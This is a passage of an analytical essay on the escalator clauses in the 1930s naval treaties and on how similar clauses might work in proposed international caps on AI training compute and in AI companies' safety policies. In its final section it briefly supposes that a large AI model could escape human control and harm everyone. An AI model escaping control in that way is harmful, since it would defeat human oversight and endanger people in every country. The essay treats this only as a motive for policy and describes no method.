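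If the officers who were ready to sign had decided Japan's reply of February 1938, the three governments would have received a false assurance instead of a refusal.

### What Western intelligence believed

The "persistent reports" that Hull cited in 1938 came at least partly from the naval attachés in Tokyo. Rumours, some from Italy, had led Captain Harold Bemis, who had succeeded Rogers, to review everything his office knew. On 20 January he reported that Japan was building two battleships of considerably more than 35,000 tons, with 16-inch guns, and might soon begin more. Bemis had doubted the rumours, but most of his foreign colleagues believed the ships were that large. The British, French and German attachés all put them at 45,000 tons, and the Italian at 46,000 or possibly more. Only the Soviet attaché thought they would barely exceed 35,000.

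The attachés' agreement was weaker evidence than it looked, because they regularly exchanged information and might have been repeating the same few rumours. Hull was therefore fair to say, seven weeks later, that there was no completely convincing evidence. None of the attachés seems to have seen a ship or a plan.

Estimates did not improve as the ships neared completion. The Office of Naval Intelligence was the American navy's intelligence branch.

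| Date | Source of estimate | Displacement (tons) | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1936 | American attaché, on Japanese designs | 45,000 to 55,000 | Not stated |
| January 1938 | Most foreign attachés in Tokyo | 45,000 to 50,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
| October 1939 | American attaché | 40,000 to 43,000 | Twelve 16-inch |
| October 1942 | Office of Naval Intelligence | 35,000 | Nine 16-inch |
| December 1944 | Office of Naval Intelligence | 45,000 | Nine 16-inch |

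The best direct observation came in January 1939, when the British assistant attaché visited Nagasaki. He saw the light of welding torches through the screens and estimated from it that the hull was more than 720 feet long. The true length at the waterline was about 840 feet. If a ship had the *Musashi*'s proportions but was only 720 feet long, its displacement would have been about

64,000 × (720 ÷ 840)³ ≈ 40,300 tons

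This figure is close to the American estimate of that October, although the attachés may have reached theirs differently. A small error in length produces a large error in tonnage.

The gun estimates were wrong for a different reason. In December 1936 the British had told Grew of tests with 18-inch guns, but American analysts assumed that Japan would choose the same size of gun as their own navy. The Soviet attaché thought Japan could not machine so large a gun without imported equipment, and the Italian attaché had heard that one had burst in testing. He may have heard an old story, since Japan's first 19-inch gun had split during tests after the First World War. A second had fired successfully, which made the Japanese navy confident that it could make an 18-inch gun. As late as 1941 William Puleston, a former head of American naval intelligence, called rumours of 45,000-ton ships with 18-inch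 guns "improbable".

In February 1944 American aircraft photographed one of the ships at Truk, a Japanese base in the Pacific. Specialists estimated that it displaced at least 60,000 tons, the size they thought necessary to carry nine 18-inch guns, and then argued that such a ship would be impractical. By April 1945, when the *Yamato* sailed on its last voyage, American staff officers were using the correct calibre for its guns.

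The error directly affected the protocol of 1938, which left the gun limit at 16 inches. This outcome was very favourable to the Japanese navy. Its secrecy had led the treaty powers to abandon their 35,000-ton limit, but they still barred themselves from using the 18-inch gun.

### Ships that broke accepted limits

Japan had refused the limits, and Article 25 covered ships built beyond them by powers outside the treaty. Italy and Germany had accepted limits but concealed ships that exceeded them. According to Navy General Board, of the six powers then working on battleships, only Britain, France and the United States felt they had to comply.

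Italy laid down the *Littorio* and a sister ship while the Washington treaty still bound it to 35,000 tons, so both ships broke that treaty. Germany's legal position in July 1936 is less clear. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, reads the 1935 agreement with Britain as requiring Germany to follow the Washington and London restrictions, but that agreement mainly committed Germany to the 35 per cent ratio. The 1937 agreement did set a limit of 35,000 tons, and Germany kept giving that figure for the *Bismarck*.

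The ratio gave Germany a further reason to understate its ships. On paper, its four new battleships, two of 26,000 tons and two of 35,000, used 122,000 tons of its allowance. They actually totalled roughly 146,000 tons, so Germany seemed to have 24,000 tons more unused allowance than it did. Japan had also understated the size of cruisers while the 1930 treaty still bound it. It announced the *Mogami* class as ships of 8,500 tons with 6.1-inch guns, but the first displaced over 11,000 tons in normal condition. The navy had secretly required that the yards be able to replace the guns quickly with 8-inch ones if Japan left the treaties, and it later replaced them.

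The 1930 clause could not be invoked against the *Mogami* class, because Article 21 applied only to building by powers outside Part III. Article 25 of the 1936 treaty covered any power "not a party", and its wording included Germany, which had an agreement with Britain but never joined the treaty. If the *Bismarck* had been known to displace 41,000 tons, it might therefore have justified escalation. Italy was also not a party until December 1938. But the drafters had in mind states that refused the limits, and provided no procedure for a state that agreed to them and secretly broke them.

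The other parties could only accuse the offender. Navy General Board notes that this was a serious step, because it meant alleging a breach of international law and needed solid evidence, which nobody had. Putting the 1938 question to Berlin or Rome, as the British did to Tokyo, would have been useless because the German and Italian governments had already given the answer the British wanted. A government that gave a false answer therefore ran less risk than one that refused to answer. Joseph Maiolo, a historian who has studied the Admiralty's technical intelligence on Germany, found that British officers had some suspicions but generally planned on the basis of the German figures.

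Once Germany and Italy accepted the 1938 protocol's limit of 45,000 tons, the real sizes of the *Littorio* and the *Bismarck* fell within it. Germany and the Soviet Union then broke the new limit too. In July 1938, within about two weeks of accepting it, the Soviet Union laid down a battleship designed for more than 58,000 tons. A year later, Germany laid down one of more than 50,000 tons, three months after promising to respect the limits on individual ships. Neither country finished its ship.

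### War suspends the treaty

In late August 1939 Admiralty officials considered whether any part of the naval treaties was worth keeping if war came with Germany. They concluded that "even with the greatest exercise of ingenuity" they could save so little that it would be more practical to abandon the treaties altogether.

Britain used Article 24 to suspend all its treaty obligations on 3 September, the day it declared war. The State Department (1939) replied that it had taken due note. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and India then suspended all of theirs, as did France on 10 September (Bullitt, 1939, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*).

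On 21 September Washington began the consultation required by Article 24, asking its ambassador in Paris to raise the matter with the French, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*. In a telegram that arrived the next day, Bullitt wrote that he was telling the French that the United States intended to suspend. Hull gave formal notice on 2 October.

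The 1938 consultation had produced a new limit because Britain and France feared having none and a deadline was approaching. In 1939 the belligerents did not want a limit, so the neutral United States had nothing to negotiate. The treaty's obligations never resumed, because it expired at the end of 1942, during the war.

### Did the clauses delay rearmament?

Historians have mostly judged the naval treaties as a whole and paid less attention to the escalator clauses. The harshest judgement is that limitation left the democracies unprepared. Goldstein and Maurer (1994), in *The Washington Conference, 1921-22*, write in their introduction that Britain and the United States "did not rearm quickly enough in the 1930s" because of the arms control system. In the foreword, Ernest May traces an earlier version of the argument to Harold and Margaret Sprout, who published the first serious history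 of the conference in 1940. The Sprouts credited the conference with preventing an arms race, but thought it had encouraged false hopes that the democracies were slow to give up. Kaufman (1990), in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, reached a similarly critical verdict after studying American policy from 1921 to 1936.

The main evidence against this view is that the United States did not build what the treaties allowed. *Naval Treaties* (Krepon 2012), an article on the website Arms Control Wonk, cites Henry Stimson's memoirs, which blame Congress and the President, "supported by the public", for the lack of new ships after 1930. Stimson had negotiated the 1930 treaty and was defending his own work. But the article also reports, independently of Stimson, that in 1936 American plans did not aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Kaufman's side can reply that the treaties may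 have helped create the public mood that kept Congress from spending, though the Depression and the wish to stay out of foreign quarrels would have existed anyway.

The dates suggest that the treaty accounts for about eight months at most of the gap of nearly 32 months between the *Yamato* and the first American 45,000-ton battleship. Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937. The treaty powers could not lay down ships larger than 35,000 tons until the end of June 1938, and the American keel followed in June 1940. The other 24 months went on design, funding and preparation. The American navy also laid down four 35,000-ton ships between July 1939 and February 1940, when it could legally have built bigger ones, because it had that design ready.

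Industrial capacity limited British battleship building more than the treaty did. In January 1936 the government approved a schedule of ten new battleships by 1940–41, and the 1936 treaty did not limit numbers. The bottleneck was the manufacture of heavy guns. In April 1937 Admiralty officials discussed arming an extra ship with four 15-inch turrets that had been in storage since the 1920s. The idea eventually led to the *Vanguard*, completed in 1946.

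The complaint that rivals set the pace is stronger when applied to the quality of ships. Malcolm Muir's *Rearming in a Vacuum*, a study of American naval intelligence on Japan's battleships, argues that ignorance of the *Yamato* led the Americans to design against "irrelevant benchmarks", such as expiring treaty limits and British ships they would never fight. But the navy also wanted fast battleships to escort its carriers and deal with Japan's older fast battleships, and the *Yamato* was not the right benchmark for that either. The heavier *Montana* class might have met the *Yamato* on equal terms, but the navy gave the steel to carriers and then cancelled the class in July 1943.

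The mistake had little effect in battle. The *Yamato* and the *Musashi* spent much of the war idle. American aircraft sank the *Musashi* in October 1944 and the *Yamato* in April 1945.

### Did they keep the parties together?

Other historians put more weight on relations among the governments that stayed in the system. Hall, who worked in British and American archives, thinks the treaties failed to stop naval rivalry but let Britain give up its supremacy to the United States gracefully, under the name of parity. Maiolo, in *The Royal Navy and Nazi Germany* (1998), used Admiralty records to show that British naval leaders saw agreements on ship types as a way to steer foreign building, including Germany's, into forms Britain could handle. On this view the limits were part of British naval strategy, so Britain had reason to repair them when Japan stayed out.

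The case for the clauses is strongest for 1930, when Britain would probably have refused fixed totals without Article 21. It also holds for 1938, when three governments with different interests replaced one limit with another instead of abandoning the system, and kept reporting their programmes in advance. However, these reports were reliable only between Britain, France and the United States, which were unlikely to fight one another. Britain most needed information about Germany, whose figures were false.

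Hall also concludes that the system broke down because it was "neither geographically nor technically comprehensive". The escalator clauses dealt with the geographical weakness by providing for states outside the limits, but they did not address the technical one, and by 1941 carrier aircraft mattered more than the size of a battleship's guns.

### Had Japan already decided?

Emily Goldman's *Sunken Treaties* (1994) applies arms control theory to the naval treaties. It distinguishes agreements that limit forces and also settle political disputes from those that only set technical limits. The Washington conference of 1921–22 belongs to the first kind, since it also produced treaties on the Pacific and China. The 1936 treaty was technical, because it only limited ship tonnage and gun calibres after Japan had left the talks. No escalator clause could have resolved the dispute over Japan's aims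 in Asia.

Stephen Pelz's *Race to Pearl Harbor* (1974) uses Japanese as well as British and American records, and stresses the Japanese navy's determination to escape the ratios. It also argues that the building race that followed helped bring on the war, because Japanese naval leaders saw American construction overtaking their own. The design dates support the point about the navy's determination. Japan chose the *Yamato*'s guns in October 1935, ordered the ship before the 1936 treaty came into force, and had laid down both the *Yamato* and its sister ship before anyone escalated. The warning in *Navy Strength* that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did was therefore misleading. The next battleship Japan laid down, in 1940, was of the same class. Japan planned a later class with even larger guns but never began building it.

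The clauses could not change Japan's first two ships, but they did affect the limits that other governments accepted and the terms on which those governments dealt with one another. Pelz's second argument raises the possibility that American escalation increased Japanese fears. Any such effect of the 45,000-ton limit must have been small compared with that of the far larger American building programme of 1940, which came after the treaty was suspended.

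### A treaty without an escalator clause

The 1936 treaty would probably never have existed without Article 25. Roosevelt had told his delegates to accept limits on individual ships only if the treaty included an escape clause, and without the United States the British would have been trying to maintain limits that their strongest partner had not accepted.

If the three governments had signed the 1936 treaty without escalator clauses, the Americans would have faced the reports of 45,000-ton Japanese ships in March 1938 while bound to 35,000 tons until the end of 1942. They might have broken the treaty, perhaps arguing that circumstances had changed. Britain's limits with Germany and the Soviet Union would then probably have collapsed, with no 45,000-ton ceiling to replace them. Germany and the Soviet Union soon ignored that ceiling, so its absence would have made little difference to the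 tonnage built. The damage to confidence in later agreements, which was Davis's worry, might have been greater.

The United States might instead have kept to the treaty, and the war would then have released it after eighteen months. The only battleships above 35,000 tons that any party laid down before the suspension of 1939 were the *Lion* and its sister ship, and neither was completed. A treaty with the war clause but without Article 25 would therefore not have made any finished battleship illegal. It could still have changed what the Americans built, because their navy ordered its first 45,000-ton ships in July 1939, two months before the war. Without permission to exceed 35,000 tons, the navy would probably have ordered more of the smaller ships it already knew how to build.

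## Conditional limits on AI computing power, 2023 to 2026

No treaty in force in December 2026 limits how much computing power a country or company may use to train an AI model. Researchers have proposed such limits since at least 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil outlined a treaty for a single worldwide cap. Most proposals measure computing power in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that chips perform during training, when software adjusts a model's internal values to fit large amounts of data. FLOP would serve roughly the same purpose as standard displacement did for warships, because a developer can estimate it in advance and it gives a rough idea of how capable the finished model will be.

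The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which developers have extra duties to assess and report risks. They may still train and sell models above it.

### Treaty proposals and the states outside them

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and inspect those above 10²². By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, just as the *Hood* exceeded the Washington limit of 35,000 tons.

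The coalition would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by two MIRI researchers, has a "presumption of denial" for such sales. The Washington treaty's similar rule on warships for foreign navies could not restrain countries with their own shipyards, but few countries could make their own advanced AI chips. In a defence of the plan, MIRI notes that a single Dutch firm makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors in a couple of plants. China is trying to copy each step, but under this plan it would be a member of the coalition.

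If a non-party began a prohibited training run anyway, each party could respond first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks, seizures or military strikes on data centres. The parties would promise not to treat such an attack on one of them as a provocation, but a non-party would have made no such promise and might well fight back.

Neither draft allows a party to train above the cap because a non-party has done so. In the earlier version, a majority of a fifteen-member council could have changed the cap. In the newer one, the United States and China must both consent to a permanent increase, although the head of the coalition's technical body can change the cap for thirty days in an emergency. If the two powers disagree, the cap stays where it is, so the MIRI rule favours the more cautious of them. In 1938 the old naval limit would have lapsed if the governments had failed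 to agree, which favoured the government least worried about having no limit.

A party could leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable, and after leaving it would still risk attack if it tried to build superintelligence, so a government alarmed by a holdout could not use this exit to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project elsewhere against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. MIRI likewise writes that parties with their own hardware might "join the race instead" if they were not certain of stopping a non-party's project. The plan gives them no option between keeping the cap and abandoning it.

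A paper by Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is mainly about the end of an agreement. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a compute cap, while weaker but capable states have not. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

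Finke chose a four-month notice period by imagining a non-signatory that has enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so a party that gave notice at once would be free to train by the time the outsider was ready. Of these proposals, this provision is the closest to an escalator clause, but it releases one party from the whole agreement, whereas Article 21 of the 1930 treaty let a party exceed particular limits and kept the rest in force. The provision also works as planned only if the party notices the construction when it begins.

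If no non-signatory could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw, partly because the Washington treaty, which had no such right, was relatively successful. Japan still ended that treaty for everyone.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, proposed by the Dutch non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, would require audits above a compute threshold and let a network of government safety institutes pause development if they judged the risks unacceptable. Its condition is a danger found in the parties' own models, and meeting that condition tightens the rules. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would have to declare large training runs and let each other monitor them, but could still carry them out. This would resemble the advance notice of building programmes in the 1936 treaty, without the limits on ships. Daley thinks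 it plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

Opponents of a treaty cite the naval precedent too. *AI Dialogue with China*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing binding. It was written shortly before a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to the essay, Japan left the Washington system and built freely, while its former partners were left with navies organised around limits Japan no longer recognised.

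This argument has some merit, but the essay leaves out that the remaining parties then raised their own limit, and the treaty explains only a small part of the American delay in building larger battleships. Its second example is stronger. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. No escalator clause would have helped the countries that kept to the convention, because they did not see the programme, just as none helped against the false figures for the *Bismarck*.

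The escalator clauses of the London treaties do not appear in Finke's survey of past agreements, the R Street essay or MIRI's defence of its plan for non-parties, though one might expect them there. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty as a precedent for scrapping existing ships and declaring what a country owns.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

Some AI companies have written provisions of this kind for themselves. The leading developers publish voluntary safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and the safeguards they apply when a model has one. These safeguards can include filters that block questions about biological weapons and protection against theft of the model.

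OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the clearest case, because it allows the company to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to OpenAI (2026), the April 2025 version was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks on 28 May 2026. In announcing the change, OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

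OpenAI would decide for itself whether its clause applied, as Britain did in 1936, and its public acknowledgement resembles the notice that Article 21 required. The promise about overall risk has no naval counterpart, because no government had to show that its extra destroyers left the world as safe as before. The trigger is also wider. Article 21 excluded building by the treaty's parties, but OpenAI's clause covers any other leading developer, including one that has just lowered its safeguards in response to another. If several companies had such clauses, each could cite the previous company's reduction, and their safeguards could fall step by step until they were only slightly better than those of the least careful developer. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause was among the points critics attacked in the new framework.

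Anthropic develops the Claude models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. An appendix contains commitments that would keep it in line with them if it could be confident that the other relevant developers were doing the same. The 14-inch gun limit depended on the other powers in the same way.

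Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The company says this has not yet happened. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has a commercial reason to accept it and decides for itself how confident it is about its rivals.

Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped a pledge to pause development if its models far outstripped safety research, and that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were racing ahead. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. GovAI, a British research centre, worried in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that other companies would use the change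 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, but it still preferred honesty about constraints to promises that nobody would keep.

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its February 2025 safety framework, writing that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. According to Semafor, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

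Companies need escalator clauses less than states do, because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The clauses matter mainly as a record of what each company thinks would justify doing less.

### The price of a way out

Political scientists have studied escape clauses mostly in trade agreements, where a government may want to raise a tariff again to protect a struggling industry. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained in 2001 why governments include them. A government signing a treaty does not know how much pressure its voters and industries will later put on it. Without an escape clause, it may refuse to sign, or sign and then break the agreement as soon as that pressure becomes strong, after which its partners retaliate and the agreement may collapse. An escape clause lets it suspend its obligations temporarily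 and then resume them.

If departing costs nothing, however, every government will do it whenever it is convenient. If it costs too much, a government under heavy pressure will break the agreement outright. Rosendorff and Milner concluded that the clause should carry a price between these extremes:

benefit of departing in an ordinary year < price < benefit of departing in an exceptional year

A country that suspends a trade commitment may have to compensate the other countries or accept their retaliation. Under Article 21 the only penalty was the embarrassment of giving reasons in public, which no longer deterred anyone by the end of 1936.

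Barbara Koremenos, who has studied large samples of treaties, distinguishes escape clauses, which suspend an obligation for a time, from withdrawal clauses, which end a country's membership. She treats renegotiation after a fixed period as a separate kind of flexibility, useful when governments do not know how an agreement will work out. Escape clauses suit temporary problems, such as a bad harvest or a slump in one industry, but a holdout's large AI model is a lasting problem because the holdout can easily copy it and keep it indefinitely. That favours renegotiating the cap, as the powers did for battleships in 1938, over suspending it and expecting everyone to return.

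The AI proposals are at opposite ends of the range. A party giving the four months' notice in Finke's proposal would lose little beyond its reputation. Under MIRI's draft, a party would have to give up its chips, so a government with a serious grievance would have reason to cheat or to leave without handing them over. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted years of sanctions. Finke argues more generally that states are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty.

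In return for exceeding the cap, a party could also accept extra inspectors for every run above it, or agree to stop after a fixed time, a promise similar to the one Britain made about its five old cruisers.

### When a holdout would be deterred

An escalator clause can also discourage a holdout from exceeding the limit in the first place. Suppose it gains an amount g for each month in which it alone trains above the cap, and suffers a total loss L once the parties are training above it as well. The parties need d months to detect the run, n months to give notice and wait, and c months to catch up. The holdout then does better to stay below the cap if

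g × (d + n + c) < L

In an invented example, the holdout gains g = 10 units a month until the other parties catch up, and then loses L = 100 units. If detection takes three months, notice four and catching up five, it gains 10 × 12 = 120 units, so it exceeds the cap. If the parties keep chips and staff ready and can catch up in one month, its gain falls to 80 and it does better to stay below the cap. But if it believes there is only a 70 per cent chance that they will respond at all, its expected loss is 70, which is less than the gain of 80, so it exceeds the cap.

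About 39 months passed between Japan's order for the *Yamato* and the laying of the first American keel for a 45,000-ton battleship. Abolishing the waiting period under Article 25 would have shortened this by only three months.

For AI the proportions may be very different. Scher and colleagues measure computing power in units of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and calculate that sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a data centre with 100,000 of them could perform ten times as many in about 28 hours. Real training runs take much longer because engineers have to prepare them and deal with failures. Still, parties that kept their chips could catch up far sooner than any navy could build a battleship. They would lose some of this advantage under the MIRI plan, because its ban on most research into better training methods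 would leave them with fewer people who knew how to do that research.

Detection would then take up most of the delay. Daley points out that discovering a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Earlier detection needs closer access to data centres, which also hold commercial and military secrets. A state that fears espionage will restrict access, and the remaining uncertainty gives opponents of the treaty a reason to demand more inspection. Technology alone does not settle how much inspection is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

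The condition also assumes that the holdout has something to lose later. A small state that provokes the United States and China into training much larger models could end up further behind than before, so its L may be large. L may be close to zero for a strong state that expects a race anyway, and Japan had already planned for one. MIRI worries most about a state that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone can stop it. A promise to catch up will not deter such a state, because it does not expect ever to suffer the loss.

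### One training run under three naval clauses

Suppose several large powers have capped each training run at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a non-party, X, performs one of 10²⁵ FLOP on 2,000 H100s. By Scher and colleagues' estimates, the run would take about 58 days and the chips would cost about $62 million, at a 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for sixteen. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000, so X might well finish unnoticed. In this example, the parties learn of the run on day 60.

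| Design | What sets it off | When the parties may exceed the cap | New limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate increase (1930) | One party judges that X's run affects its security | Day 60, as soon as it gives notice | The figure it names, with the others in proportion |
| Default on a date (1937) | X has not accepted the cap by the deadline | From the deadline, whether or not X trains anything | A higher figure already in the treaty |
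| Consultation (1938) | The parties accept reports that X has exceeded the cap | About day 150, after three months of talks | The figure they agree on, or none if they fail |

A proportionate increase would need a cap on total training, because Article 21 applied to total tonnage, whereas a limit on each training run is closer to a limit on the size of each ship. If the treaty also gave three parties annual totals in the old 5:5:3 ratio, and the first claimed another 10²⁵ FLOP to match X, the second could claim the same and the third 6 × 10²⁴. Together, the parties could then add 2.6 times as much training as the first party needed to match X.

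If the limit on each run stayed in force, that extra allowance would amount to 26 runs at the cap. The parties could train more models, but none as large as X's. This might be enough if they needed many specialised systems to defend themselves, but a government that wanted to match X's model would soon ask for an exception to the limit on each run as well.

The 1937 design avoids any argument about evidence. The treaty might set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP if all the named states accepted it by a certain day, and at 10²⁵ otherwise. If X were one of those states, it could raise the cap to 10²⁵, but no higher, by not accepting. The lower cap would not return if X joined a year later. Developers would also have to order chips and plan data centres before they knew which cap applied, much as the Admiralty had to order battleship guns before Japan replied.

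Finke's plan also has a default that takes effect on a set date, since the cap ends after five years unless the parties agree to keep it. Under this plan the signatories hold the veto, so a party that wants to leave need only refuse an extension.

Consultation is the slowest of the three. By day 150, X could have completed two runs of this size and be well into a third. The parties would also have to estimate the size of X's run before choosing a new ceiling, and a wrong estimate could mislead them, as one did in 1938. If they knew that X had 2,000 chips but thought it had used them for one month instead of two, they would put the run at about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and might set the ceiling at half the run's true size. Asking X would help little, because X could refuse to answer, and that would prove no more than Japan's silence did.

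A three-month wait might still be worthwhile, since the parties could use it to press X to stop and might be able to catch up quickly afterwards. Whether they then chose a modest ceiling would depend largely on whether the old cap lapsed or stayed in force if the talks failed.

All three designs would miss a holdout that stayed below the cap and trained more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after two years X could use about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a level that had taken 10²⁵. Under a trigger that counted only FLOP, this would be a trivial excess.

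### Whether loosening the cap adds to the danger

A larger battleship threatened its owner's enemies but not its owner. Many supporters of a compute cap think a large enough model could escape human control and harm everyone, including the country that trained it. If they are right, a party that answers a holdout's training run with one of its own increases the risk of disaster.

Some more invented numbers show how fast the danger could grow. Suppose each run above the cap has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe. If X trains alone, the risk is 2 per cent. If three parties each answer with a run of their own, it is

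1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8 per cent

Such a clause could still reduce the risk by deterring X, but only if it deterred X strongly. If X had an even chance of training without the clause, the overall risk would be 1 per cent. With the clause, that chance would have to fall below about 13 per cent (1 ÷ 7.8) to reduce the overall risk. This is the strongest reason for MIRI's approach, in which the parties would keep to the cap themselves and respond by cutting off or disabling the holdout's chips.

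But the calculation assumes that the parties would have signed without the clause. Roosevelt would not have accepted the 1936 limits without one, and governments may be no more willing to hold back on AI than on battleships. If the three powers refused to sign and trained large models, X would do so too, and the risk would be the full 7.8 per cent. A treaty with a clause that left X an even chance of training would halve the risk to 3.9 per cent. On these figures, the clause lowers the risk if the powers would otherwise refuse to sign, but raises it if they would have signed anyway.

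Anthropic's argument about its rivals is also relevant, because runs by careful parties under inspection might be much safer than X's. If the parties' three runs each had a 0.5 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk would be about 3.5 per cent instead of 7.8. That is still more than the 2 per cent from X alone, so greater care weakens the objection but does not answer it.

The objection is also weaker if the main danger is what X would do with its model. A government might fear that X would use the model for cyberattacks or to build weapons, and not be worried about the model escaping control. A comparable model of its own might then help the government defend itself or deter X, as a 45,000-ton battleship was supposed to do. Finke lists both misuse and loss of control among the reasons states might have for a cap, and a clause that makes sense for one danger may be reckless for the other.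 But a single FLOP figure covers both, and nobody can reliably predict before training which abilities a model will have.

The 1930 treaty suggests a way to reduce the conflict, because Article 21 let a party respond to an outside power's shipbuilding in a different category of ship, such as by building destroyers against submarines. The parties to a compute cap could likewise agree that a holdout's training run would allow them something other than larger runs of their own, perhaps money and computing power for defending networks, or permission to use existing models in ways the treaty otherwise restricted. Such a response would not create a more powerful model, but it would protect the parties only as long as their existing models could cope with the one the holdout had trained.
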